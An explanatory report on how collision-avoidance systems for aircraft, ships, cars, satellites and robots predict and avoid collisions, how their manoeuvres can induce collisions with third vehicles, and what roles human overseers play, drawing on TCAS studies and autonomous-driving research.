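# Human oversight of autonomous collision-avoidance systems and the effect of their manoeuvres on nearby traffic

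## What does a collision-avoidance system do, and where does a person come in?

A collision-avoidance system predicts collisions and either advises or carries out manoeuvres to prevent them. Aircraft, ships, cars and satellites all use such systems. In aviation, they are the last of several layers of protection. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the design of the airspace first (eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes, westbound ones at even altitudes) and air traffic controllers' instructions second. The collision-avoidance system acts after both, mostly in the final minute before a collision would occur.

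*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces the airborne system back to 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. After two more collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, the US Congress required an onboard system. This became the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), now compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. A European Union rule (2025) requires the current version of TCAS or its successor, ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. The rule does not cover unmanned aircraft. Between 1970 and 2025, jet traffic grew eightfold, yet the rate of mid-air collisions fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one in 650 million flight hours, because of TCAS,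 better air traffic control and better training.

### Detect, predict, choose, act

These systems all follow roughly the same four steps. They detect the traffic around them, predict where it will go, choose a manoeuvre if they predict a risk of collision, and then act or tell somebody to act. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Ship collision avoidance methods*, count five components on a ship because they separate predicting every vessel's movements from checking for danger. The vehicle carrying the system is called the own vehicle, and the vehicle or object it is trying to avoid is called the intruder.

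In a two-ship example, the own ship sails north at 4 metres per second, about 8 knots. First, its radar detects an intruder 1,600 m to the east and 2,550 m to the north, sailing west at 3 metres per second.

For the second step, the simplest assumption is that both ships hold their course and speed. Seen from the own ship, the intruder then drifts west at 3 metres per second and south at 4. Write x and y for the intruder's present position relative to the own ship, and u and v for its relative velocity. After t seconds the squared distance between the ships is (x + ut)² + (y + vt)², and this is smallest when

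t = −(xu + yv) / (u² + v²)

With x = 1,600, y = 2,550, u = −3 and v = −4, that gives 15,000 / 25 = 600 seconds, or ten minutes from now. The intruder will then be 200 m west and 150 m north of the own ship, so the miss distance is √(200² + 150²) = 250 m. This time and distance together define the closest point of approach.

Suppose the captain wants at least half a nautical mile (926 m) between ships. A pass at 250 m is too close, so the third step begins. If the own ship slows to 2 metres per second, the same formula gives a miss distance of 1,234 m. If it turns right and heads east at its original speed, the miss distance is 2,550 m. Both figures ignore the time a real ship needs to slow down or turn. The fourth step is to carry out one of these two manoeuvres.

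TCAS works in much the same way, but vertically. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and when the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small enough, it calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest instruction in that direction that gives enough. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet. Limiting or stopping the climb would give too little, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would give enough, so the pilot hears an instruction to descend at that rate, even though 2,500 feet per minute was also an option. These instructions are called resolution advisories.

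### A third vehicle

The sketch also includes another ship, 1,000 m east and 1,000 m south of the own ship, sailing north at the same 4 metres per second. As long as neither ship changes course, they stay the same distance apart. This other ship is a third party, meaning any other nearby vehicle that the manoeuvre may affect.

| What the own ship does | Closest distance to the intruder | Closest distance to the third ship |
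|---|---|---|
| Keeps its course and speed | 250 m | 1,414 m |
| Slows to 2 metres per second | 1,234 m | 1,000 m |
| Turns east at 4 metres per second | 2,550 m | 0 m, after 250 seconds |

The turn is by far the best manoeuvre for avoiding the intruder, but it takes the own ship straight into the third party about four minutes later. Slowing down would have avoided both. A system that tracks only the intruder and maximises the distance from it will choose the turn. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn against tuning an airborne system this way, because maximising the distance from one aircraft may create a conflict with another.

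The sketch, like straight-line prediction, leaves out the response of the third ship's crew. They would probably see the turn coming and act, which could make things better or worse.

### Resolved, unresolved and induced collisions

Engineers judge whether a system does more good than harm by simulating the same encounters with and without it and comparing the results. In *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis*, Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith (2009) sort the collisions into three groups. A resolved collision happens only without the system, an unresolved one happens either way, and an induced one happens only with the system.

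Strictly, the study counts near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The probability of an impact is hard to calculate once two aircraft are that close, so researchers estimate the probability of a near collision instead.

The risk ratio combines the groups into one number, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In an invented set of 10,000 encounters, 100 end in a near collision when no vehicle has the system. With the system, 90 of those 100 are resolved and 10 remain, but another 5 encounters that would have been safe now end in a near collision. The risk ratio is (10 + 5) / 100 = 0.15. A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every near collision and causes none, 1 means it has no net benefit, and anything above 1 means it does net harm. In modelling that Katz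 and colleagues cite, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when only one of the two aircraft carries it, a risk ratio of about 0.125.

A second system that left 14 near collisions unresolved and induced only 1 would also score 0.15, even though the first system puts five times as many people in other vehicles in danger they would not otherwise have faced.

The result also depends on which vehicles the simulation includes. If any pass inside half a nautical mile counts as a near collision, the turn in the ship example resolves one and induces one, for a ratio of 1. Without the third ship, the same turn would count as a complete success. A badly timed manoeuvre can also induce a collision when there are only two vehicles, by bringing the own vehicle closer to an intruder that would have missed it. But in the simulations by Billingsley and colleagues, encounters with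 two intruders produced about five times as many induced near collisions as encounters with one.

Investigators can rerun an encounter only in a simulator. After a real near miss, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without the manoeuvre, and they may not be able to tell an induced collision from an unresolved one with any certainty.

### From seconds to days

The four kinds of system differ in what they control, and even more in how long they have.

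TCAS advises only climbs and descents. Slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration give the timing of its two alerts. The crew first hears "Traffic, traffic" between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest point of approach, depending on altitude. This helps them find the other aircraft by eye, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. The resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point of approach. Newer systems for unmanned aircraft can also advise turns, partly because many such aircraft cannot climb or descend fast enough.

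A ship usually has minutes to change course or speed, as in the example above, while a car has a second or two. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres every second. An automatic system that detects an obstacle ahead brakes, or in some cars steers, without waiting for the driver.

Satellites are at the other extreme. Ground networks track objects in orbit and warn operators of each predicted close approach, or conjunction. After filtering, about two warnings per satellite per week call for a closer look, according to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026). If the risk is high enough, the satellite changes its orbit slightly, hours or days before the conjunction.

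Some collision-avoidance systems only advise and others act, and both kinds can be found on the same type of vehicle. TCAS advises, but on some Airbus airliners the autopilot can fly the advisory. Huang and colleagues describe how, on a ship with a crew, the navigation system provides information and an alarm, and the officer on watch decides what to do. On an unmanned ship, the guidance system decides when and how to manoeuvre. *CAMmary* (2025), a review of methods for designing satellite manoeuvres, calls an operation autonomous if it runs without human intervention in real time, whether the computer is on the satellite or on the ground.

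### What the person does

The most direct role is to approve each manoeuvre, which engineers call having a human in the loop. The vehicle stays on its path unless the person agrees. Many satellite operators work like this. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) web page *Collision avoidance* describes a process in which software screens the conjunctions, calculates the risk and optimises the manoeuvre, while an analyst on call makes the final decision on whether to manoeuvre. Operators keep the analyst because a wrong decision can lose them the satellite, and too many manoeuvres use up its fuel and interrupt its work. *CAMmary* argues that this arrangement will soon become too costly and impractical as conjunctions multiply.

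A human on the loop watches the system, and the manoeuvre goes ahead unless the person stops or changes it. A pilot who lets the autopilot fly a resolution advisory is in this position, as is a driver, very briefly, when the car begins to brake by itself.

A pilot who flies the advisory by hand doesn't fit either description well. The aircraft won't manoeuvre unless the pilot moves the controls, which resembles giving approval. But the pilot is supposed to follow the advisory at once, and the five seconds that TCAS allows for a response include hardly any time to think it over.

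People also shape manoeuvres long before they happen, by setting the probability of collision that triggers them. The European Space Agency typically orders a manoeuvre when that probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. SpaceX, whose satellites apply their threshold automatically, uses 1 in 100,000, and *CAMmary* puts the result at about 12 manoeuvres per satellite per year. A lower threshold removes more of the risk from each conjunction, but it also gives other operators more orbit changes to keep up with.

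The last role is to review past encounters, which can change how the system behaves in later ones. Lincoln Laboratory, the US research centre that helped to develop TCAS, and its partners examined more than four years of American records and found that most resolution advisories came during normal, safe flying. About half involved aircraft whose pilots were deliberately keeping 500 feet apart by eye. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe how findings like these were used in designing the successor to TCAS.

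A person in any of these roles can prevent a collision or cause one. In the three-ship example, an officer who looks out of the window, sees the third ship and slows down instead of turning prevents a collision that the system was about to induce. If the system instead correctly slows the ship, an officer who has not noticed the intruder might think the delay is pointless and speed up again, which restores the 250 m pass.

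When a collision-avoidance system steers to avoid one vehicle, how much does it endanger others nearby? When does a person overseeing the system reduce that danger, and when do they increase it?

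## Why is it hard to predict how others will react to a manoeuvre?

The three-ship example left out what the third ship's crew would do when they saw the own ship turning towards them. A collision-avoidance system needs a forecast that changes with the manoeuvre it is considering to allow for their reaction. Neither TCAS nor its successor, ACAS X, has such a forecast. Researchers working on self-driving cars have built some, with mixed results.

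### From straight lines to reactions

The simplest forecast is the straight-line one used to find the closest point of approach, which assumes that others will hold their course and speed. It is usually good enough for a ship in open water, but on the road the error grows quickly. If the driver ahead brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the forecast puts that car 6 m too far forward after two seconds and 24 m too far after four.

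A more careful forecast spreads probability over many paths around the straight line. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes how ACAS X does this. The system models an aircraft's future as a series of accelerations with known probabilities, and a computer works out in advance which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. A near mid-air collision has a penalty of 1, and an alert has a penalty of 0.0025. Ignoring the smaller penalties, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than 0.25 percentage points. The probabilities assigned to the intruder's accelerations stay the same whatever the aircraft carrying the system does.

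Learned forecasts come from neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look et al., 2026) uses a network called SMART, which divides each vehicle's path into half-second pieces. SMART uses the map and all the vehicles' movements so far to calculate the probability of each possible next piece for every vehicle. It then randomly picks one piece per vehicle according to these probabilities, adds the pieces to the record and repeats. Eight rounds give one possible version of the next four seconds, and a new set of random choices gives another. Unlike a straight-line forecast, a learned forecast can show a car slowing down for a queue.

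The own vehicle is one of the vehicles in the model, so the others do react to it. But they react to what a typical driver in its place would do next, and the system may be about to do something else. Distelzweig and colleagues fix this with a small change. After each round they overwrite the piece drawn for the own vehicle with the matching piece of the manoeuvre under consideration, and the other vehicles' next moves follow from that. In symbols, the forecast changes from

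P(others' motion | traffic so far)

to

P(others' motion | traffic so far, own action)

where the bar means "given". A forecast that includes the own action is conditional, or interaction-aware, and one that leaves it out is unconditional. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, build the conditional forecast one step at a time. At each step the others' motion depends on what the own vehicle has done up to the step before. The simulated drivers can therefore react to a swerve once it has begun, but they know nothing of the plan behind it.

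*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes an intersection where the own vehicle must either go ahead of another car or yield to it. The forecast made without assuming either choice is that it goes first, as it did in the recording. When the researchers make it yield instead, the forecast changes for two other cars. The one it yields to gets further, which lets a third car set off earlier.

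### How the forecast changes the choice

Suppose a load falls off a lorry in front of the own car on a motorway. The next lane is empty, and another car is following close behind. The own car can brake, with a 15% chance that the car behind will run into it, or it can swerve into the empty lane. Swerving ends in a collision only if the car behind moves into the same gap. (All the figures in this example are invented, and the 15% already allows for the reaction of the driver behind.)

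When an autonomous car swerves to avoid a load ahead, the driver behind, whose view it had been blocking, sees the load too and may swerve the same way. The chance that the second car enters the same gap is then 40%. In ordinary traffic, the chance that a driver in that position moves into the next lane within a few seconds is only 5%. A forecast that uses the 5% figure ignores the effect of the swerve on the driver behind, and so makes swerving look three times as safe as braking.

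| Forecast | Risk if the own car swerves | Risk if it brakes | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 5% | 15% | Swerve |
| Conditional on the own action | 40% | 15% | Brake |

If 1,000 cars met this emergency and all of them swerved, the unconditional forecast would be 50 collisions, but 400 would occur. If they all braked instead, there would be 150.

The 5% is still correct as an average. Suppose that the car in front swerves in 1% of the recordings that produced it. Then

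5% ≈ 1% × 40% + 99% × 4.65%

and the swerves hardly affect the total. A forecast can score well on recorded traffic and still be wrong by a factor of eight in the one case that the system has to decide. The system doesn't need the exact figure, though. Any conditional estimate above 15% would lead it to brake.

An unconditional forecast can also be too pessimistic. It may show no gap for a car waiting to join a busy lane, because the cars in that lane normally keep going. If the waiting car starts to edge over, a driver may slow down and let it in.

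### Where forecasts of reactions go wrong

A forecast can't include a vehicle that the sensors have missed. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues model several sensors for unmanned aircraft, all with a range of 5 nautical miles. The radar and the camera cover 110 degrees on either side of the nose and only 15 degrees up or down, which leaves a blind sector of 140 degrees behind the aircraft. Each has a 1% chance of failing to detect an aircraft in view. The TCAS sensor covers all directions by listening for replies from other aircraft's transponders, but its bearing is typically wrong by about 10 degrees, which at 5 nautical miles is a sideways error of nearly a nautical mile.

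Failing to detect a vehicle can lead a system to mispredict how other drivers will react, even if its own vehicle never goes near the undetected one. For example, a driver who would normally move over to make room won't do so with a motorcycle alongside, but a system that hasn't detected the motorcycle will predict that the driver will move over.

Sensors also measure a vehicle's position and motion, but not its driver's intentions. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf give the examples of a pedestrian's body language and a parked car that may suddenly pull out. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation*, the main difference between forecast and recording was how long drivers waited at a stop line. Some stopped for several seconds and others only briefly, and the way they approached the line did not necessarily indicate which they would do.

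Human drivers cope with this uncertainty by assuming that others will follow the rules. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) builds this habit into a model of how people avoid collisions. The simulated driver assumes that oncoming cars will stay in their lane and give way when they should. Once it observes a violation, it drops the assumption and allows for every physically possible movement. Without such an assumption, nobody could drive fluently, since any oncoming car might swerve across the road. But the forecast improves only after the other driver has begun to do something dangerous, when little time is left to use it.

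Emergencies are also rare in the recordings used to train forecasting models. Distelzweig and colleagues note that driving data consist mostly of ordinary lane keeping and include few situations in which drivers must respond to one another. To measure the 40% in the lorry example to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 370 recordings of a car swerving with another close behind. If one recording in 100 contained such a swerve, they would have to collect about 37,000 recordings, and real emergency swerves are much rarer than that.

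Recordings also go out of date, because people change their behaviour once automated vehicles arrive. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers expected to "bully" self-driving cars, which they saw as cautious and law-abiding. A forecast based on traffic between human drivers would not reflect this behaviour.

Even with perfect sensors and plentiful data, another driver's reaction would remain hard to predict because that driver is also trying to anticipate the system. Suppose two cars are heading for the same gap. Each should go if the other waits, and wait if the other goes. To predict the other driver's choice, the system has to predict what that driver expects the system's car to do, which depends in turn on what the driver thinks the system will predict. Either car going first would be a stable outcome, and the cars' positions and speeds may give no reason to prefer one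 over the other.

A pedestrian may stay on the kerb even when a car gives way, because a car that yields comfortably can give too weak a signal, according to *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025). The planner in that study therefore considers how the pedestrian is likely to react to each manoeuvre, and in ambiguous situations it chooses one that shows the car's intention more clearly.

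### Why systems treat vehicles in pairs

In principle, a system could work out the best manoeuvres for all the vehicles together, taking every reaction into account, but there are too many situations to consider for this to be practical.

Asmar and Kochenderfer describe an encounter with a single intruder using five variables. Their grid has 31 values for the intruder's relative altitude, 25 for the own aircraft's vertical speed, 25 for the intruder's vertical speed, 41 for the time to a potential near collision and 19 for the state of the resolution advisory. The grid therefore covers about 15 million situations, each with its own set of costs. It leaves out turns because the extra variables would have needed too much memory and computing time, even with one intruder.

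Each additional intruder adds at least three variables. If these are its relative altitude, its vertical speed and the time to a near collision, the same grid grows by a factor of 31 × 25 × 41, or 31,775. The grid then has about 480 billion situations for two intruders and about 15 quadrillion for three.

The problem is harder still if the intruders also carry collision-avoidance systems, because each system must then choose a manoeuvre without exact information about what the others have detected or how they will respond. Mathematical frameworks exist for such problems, but Asmar and Kochenderfer describe the solutions as computationally intractable in general.

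Drawing random samples of possible futures, as SMART does, avoids storing a huge table, but the number of samples needed still grows exponentially. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, calculates that the number needed to cover the possibilities for a robot among n people, looking T steps ahead, grows as 2 to the power 2nT. With five steps, that expression is about a million for two people and about a trillion for four.

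Designers therefore treat vehicles in pairs. ACAS X looks up the costs for each intruder as if no other aircraft were there, then combines them into one advisory, which introduces dangers of its own. An onboard computer can easily handle ten intruders, since this takes only ten look-ups in the same table of 15 million situations. But a table for two aircraft does not account for how a third might react, or how it limits where the intruder can go.

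### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem", which arises when a robot plans its path through a crowd without accounting for how people will react to it. Once the crowd is dense enough, the planning software finds every path ahead unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a safe way through usually exists.

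One cause is that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look. Suppose the forecast for each pedestrian widens by half a metre on either side every second. After four seconds, each person blocks a strip 4 m wide, and a few people can close off a room. Many researchers tried to solve this problem by improving the forecast for each individual.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that predicting each person's path separately could not be enough. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person was going to walk, a group approaching shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap. The robot would have to go all the way round, although the people would have let it through. Pedestrians get through crowds by making room for one another, and separate forecasts leave this out.

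Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to cross 6 m of busy floor. (Customers hardly noticed its original design, so the researchers filled it out to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat.) Their cooperative planner starts with separate forecasts for the robot and for each person nearby, and multiplies them together. It then multiplies the result by a factor for each pair at each moment:

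1 − α exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h controls the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, controls its strength. With α close to 1, the factor is nearly 0 when the two would be in the same place and nearly 1 when they are far apart. This makes futures in which people collide very improbable, and the probable futures include some in which a pedestrian steps aside for the robot. The robot takes the first step of the most probable joint future, and the planner then recalculates.

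A run counted as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. The planner with independent forecasts was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the cooperative planner. A simpler cooperative planner, with cruder forecasts of where each person was heading, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. Allowing for cooperation therefore mattered more than forecasting each person well. A third kind of planner, which only slowed or stopped for people in its way, was always safe but made no progress in crowds above 0.55 people per square metre.

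The overall figures overstate the cooperative planner's advantage because it generally ran in less dense crowds. In the four densest bands that the researchers report, the independent planner made 58 runs and the cooperative planner made 21. The independent planner's results at each density imply that about 48% of its runs would have been unsafe if it had run in the same mix of crowds as the cooperative planner. That is still about two and a half times the cooperative planner's rate, though neither planner worked in the very densest crowds.

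The independent planner often failed because of its caution. It predicted that nobody would make room, so it sent the robot along the walls to keep clear of people, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough there to avoid collisions.

### Planning with the influence on other drivers

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied a similar idea to cars and took it further. Their car chooses its actions partly for the effect that they will have on human drivers. The model assumes that the driver responds to the car's action in whatever way suits the driver best:

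u_H*(x, u_R) ≈ the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the traffic situation, u_R is the car's action, u_H is the driver's action and R_H is a score for how much the driver likes the result. The car chooses the u_R that maximises its own score, R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)). Its action affects that score both directly and through the driver's response, u_H*.

Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes how researchers estimate R_H. They record people in a driving simulator and find the weights that best explain the drivers' choices, such as how much they care about staying away from other cars or from the edge of the lane. The car and the driver influence each other, as in a two-player game, but the software solves an easier version in which the car leads and the driver follows. This avoids an endless chain in which each tries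 to guess what the other expects, but it assumes that the driver will adapt to the car.

Sadigh and colleagues found that an autonomous car changing lanes merged behind a human driver when its software treated the driver as a moving obstacle, but merged ahead when the software predicted that the driver would brake. In other situations, the car blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, or backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres; they came out of the optimisation. A user study suggested that they also worked on real people.

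### What conditional forecasts have gained so far

Better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better driving. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving planners ordinary forecasts for the ten nearest road users, those road users' true future movements, or no such information. *INTERACT* cites this work for the conclusion that accurate forecasts have so far improved planning in interactive traffic only marginally.

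*INTERACT* compares conditional and unconditional forecasts inside the same planner. The planner starts with five broad options, such as keeping to the lane or changing lanes early, and forecasts how other vehicles would react to each. It then refines each option and picks the best. The researchers tested the planner in simulations built from real driving records, in which other cars respond to the car it controls. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort and staying on the road.

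| Forecast used by the planner | Difficult scenes of many kinds | 30 lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, learned | 85.35 | 89.07 |
| Unconditional, learned | 85.49 | 84.71 |
| Straight line | 84.11 | 85.28 |

The conditional forecast made practically no difference in the mixed set of difficult scenes. In the lane changes, it scored more than four points higher than the unconditional one, but the gain came from progress along the route. None of the three versions caused a collision in the lane changes. With straight-line forecasts, the score for keeping a safe time to collision was 3.33 points lower, which is the drop that a single failure in 30 scenarios would produce. So far, the evidence that conditional forecasts help a car get through traffic is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent collisions. The lane changes were also planned, and an emergency swerve may be quite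 different.

### Do these planners count on others to yield?

Mustafa and colleagues warn that conditional forecasts, which predict how others will respond to the autonomous vehicle's planned manoeuvre, can be dangerous. If the forecasts assume that other vehicles always adapt to the autonomous one, the planner may conclude that it is safe to push in because the others will brake to avoid a collision. Drivers usually do brake, so recordings of normal traffic support this conclusion even though a driver will sometimes fail to brake.

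One study tested five planners in simulation, running each planner 20 times in each situation. All five used the same forecasting network and the same basic method for choosing a path. The other drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. In one situation the planner's car had to merge from a slip road, and in another it had to turn left across oncoming traffic.

| Forecast of the other drivers | Collisions when joining | Collisions when turning | Deadlocks when turning |
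|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Conditional on the previous plan only | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional, most likely reaction only | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Conditional, several reactions with fixed probabilities | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Conditional, several reactions with changing probabilities | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three simpler conditional planners had more collisions than the unconditional one when joining the road. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to forecasts that overestimated other drivers' willingness to yield. The numbers are small, so a difference of two collisions against none could easily be chance, though five against none is harder to attribute to chance. As in any such test, the outcome also depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are.

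The planner in the last row is the researchers' reply to the objection. For each possible manoeuvre, it samples several reactions and estimates the probability of a collision across all of them. If a driver has an 80% chance of yielding, a planner that uses only the most likely reaction treats going ahead as safe, while one that keeps both possibilities includes the 20% chance that the driver won't yield. The probabilities also change during the simulated encounter, so the planner can favour manoeuvres that will soon show what the other driver intends. It also joined the road faster than the unconditional planner, taking 8.3 seconds on average instead of 11.5.

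Another approach is to test whether the other driver will cooperate before relying on it. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that inches forward at an intersection and uses the human's response to estimate driving style or attention. This worked significantly better than only watching the driver. In Sadigh's account of the lane change, the car gives up the merge if it senses that the human driver is distracted.

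Designers can also limit how far a planner relies on any one forecast of a reaction. *INTERACT* makes each forecast for a particular manoeuvre and penalises the planner more as it moves away from that manoeuvre. Removing this penalty let the planner exploit reactions that the forecast no longer supported. The car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points in the difficult scenes and 6.7 in the lane changes.

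Returning to unconditional forecasts wouldn't remove the danger, since the planner that used them also had collisions in both situations, and the cafeteria robot had trouble along the walls. A car that never relies on anyone to yield may also encourage the bullying that Bloomfield and colleagues describe.

These replies are more convincing for planned manoeuvres than for emergencies. A car joining a road has several seconds to edge forward, watch the traffic and pull back. In the lorry example, the manoeuvring car has only a second or two, and it is already in the gap by the time the driver behind reacts. The system must act on an estimate, such as the 40%, that is based on very few recorded emergencies.

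## How can avoiding one aircraft bring another into danger?

TCAS and ACAS X both deal with each intruder separately and then combine the results into one advisory. This can fail when there is no room to avoid two aircraft at once. It can also fail when the system leaves a third aircraft out of the calculation because that aircraft poses no danger until the manoeuvre begins.

### When does another aircraft count as a threat?

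According to slides from the Federal Aviation Administration, TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when an intruder meets a horizontal and a vertical condition at the same time. For the horizontal condition, TCAS divides the distance between the aircraft by the speed at which they are closing, which gives roughly the time to the closest point of approach. For the vertical one, it divides their difference in altitude by the rate at which that difference is shrinking. Both times must fall below a threshold, which Tang, Piera and Guasch's *Coloured Petri Net-based Traffic Collision Avoidance System encounter model* gives as 30 seconds for aircraft between 10,000 and 20,000 feet. If the aircraft are closing very slowly, TCAS uses fixed distances instead of times.

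Suppose the own aircraft is flying level at 15,000 feet and an intruder is approaching head-on, at a combined speed of 900 knots. The distance between them shrinks by a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so the intruder meets the horizontal condition at 7.5 nautical miles, when it is 30 seconds away. If it is then 1,000 feet higher and descending at 2,000 feet per minute, it is also 30 seconds from the own aircraft's altitude, and TCAS issues an advisory. If it is 1,000 feet higher but flying level, TCAS issues no advisory.

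TCAS then compares a climb with a descent, giving priority to the option that doesn't cross the intruder's altitude. If its aircraft can get the required separation (400 feet at this height) by staying below the intruder, TCAS advises a descent, even if climbing past the intruder would give more separation. It keeps recalculating as the encounter develops, and can strengthen the advisory, reverse it if the intruder manoeuvres, or weaken it once the separation is large enough. Weakening the advisory matters for other traffic because it stops the aircraft from straying further from its assigned altitude than it needs to.

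According to Asmar and Kochenderfer, when TCAS detects several threats, it first chooses an advisory for each as if the others were absent. If all the advisories are in the same direction, it uses the strongest. If one calls for a climb and another for a descent, a set of rules either picks a single direction for all the threats or limits vertical speed both ways. In the second case, the pilot levels off and passes between the two threats.

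An aircraft that doesn't yet meet the conditions doesn't affect this choice. For example, a third aircraft may be flying level at 16,000 feet, directly above the point where the own aircraft will meet the intruder, when TCAS advises a climb. Once the own aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, it is 40 seconds from 16,000 feet. Ten seconds later it is 30 seconds away, and following the advisory has made the third aircraft a threat. The own aircraft is still 750 feet below, so a pilot who reacts promptly can level off in time. The danger is greater if the aircraft start closer together or the pilot climbs too fast.

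### A climb towards a third aircraft

Tang and colleagues searched for encounters in which TCAS fails even though every aircraft carries it and every pilot follows its instructions perfectly. They used a coloured Petri net, a model that lets a computer list all the situations that can follow from a starting point. Their search begins with one aircraft's path and constructs paths for the other aircraft that lead to a collision.

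In the main example, Aircraft 1 is flying level at 14,500 feet while Aircraft 2 descends towards it. Aircraft 3 is overtaking Aircraft 1 from a few hundred feet above, in a gentle climb. At 15:23:16, TCAS instructs Aircraft 2 to climb and Aircraft 1 to descend. This instruction directs Aircraft 2 towards Aircraft 3, which was previously no threat to it. Aircraft 3 can't safely descend because Aircraft 1 is underneath. TCAS detects the new threat at 15:23:28. The pilots need five seconds to respond, but after four seconds Aircraft 2 and 3 are about 40 m apart horizontally and 55 feet apart vertically, which the model counts as a collision.

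The positions that Tang and colleagues published don't match this account. Aircraft 2 never climbs but keeps descending at 100 feet per minute, as it did before the advisory, so it would have met Aircraft 3 anyway. Aircraft 3 also covers about 0.36 nautical miles per second, or 1,290 knots, which is roughly twice its stated speed.

They also describe an encounter between four aircraft. Two pairs each resolve their own conflict, but a descending aircraft from one pair then meets a climbing aircraft from the other. An advisory could plausibly induce a collision this way too, but the figures are again a problem. The two aircraft that meet were already flying level 45 feet apart in altitude, close enough to count as a collision in the model without any manoeuvre.

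The search found 2 typical patterns of induced collision with three aircraft, 8 with four and 160 with seven. These numbers don't show how likely such collisions are, since the search was designed to produce them. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the encounters may not be credible under normal air traffic control, because the aircraft fly at unusual altitudes.

### One million simulated encounters

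The 2009 study by Billingsley and colleagues gives better evidence of how often a third aircraft causes trouble, because it is based on real traffic. The American radar recordings it used contained about 400,000 encounters between two aircraft but only 3,803 in which one aircraft had encounters with two or more others within ten seconds. Over 95% of these involved three aircraft, and one involved seven.

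There were too few of these recordings to build a complete statistical model of three-aircraft encounters, so Billingsley and colleagues generated one million encounters between two aircraft and added to each a third aircraft whose path fitted that of the first. In 253,720 of the encounters, TCAS had to deal with two threats at once, using its multi-threat logic. The researchers then compared these encounters with and without the third aircraft.

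| Near mid-air collisions | One intruder | Two intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved by TCAS | 39,711 | 39,327 |
| Unresolved | 316 | 700 |
| Induced by TCAS | 203 | 1,055 |

The resolved and unresolved near collisions total 40,027 in both columns. With the third aircraft present, TCAS failed to prevent 384 more of these and induced 852 additional near collisions. It still prevented about 37 near collisions for each one it induced.

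Induced near collisions rose fivefold. Billingsley and colleagues expected some increase because there are two aircraft to come close to instead of one, which might explain a doubling. The advisories themselves probably account for much of the rest. In one simulated encounter, TCAS issues an advisory to descend to avoid an aircraft above. It then detects another aircraft below and issues an advisory to level off between the two. The pilot's aircraft avoids the first intruder but has a near collision with the second. If TCAS had tracked the second intruder earlier, the pilot might have levelled off in time to avoid both.

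A third aircraft increased the vertical distance between the first two in 42% of the encounters, often because TCAS gave a stronger advisory than it would have given for one intruder. It reduced the distance in 29% and made no difference in the other 29%.

The study also gives risk ratios for three ways of handling the two threats:

| How TCAS handles the two threats | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Resolves each one independently (physically impossible) | 2.72% |
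| Uses the multi-threat logic | 13.33% |
| Responds to only one of them, with equal likelihood | 71.77% |

The multi-threat logic removes most of the risk that comes from ignoring one intruder. The ideal of 2.72% is out of reach because the own aircraft would sometimes have to climb for one intruder and descend for the other. (Dividing the near-collision counts in the previous table doesn't reproduce these ratios, so the two sets of figures should be kept apart.)

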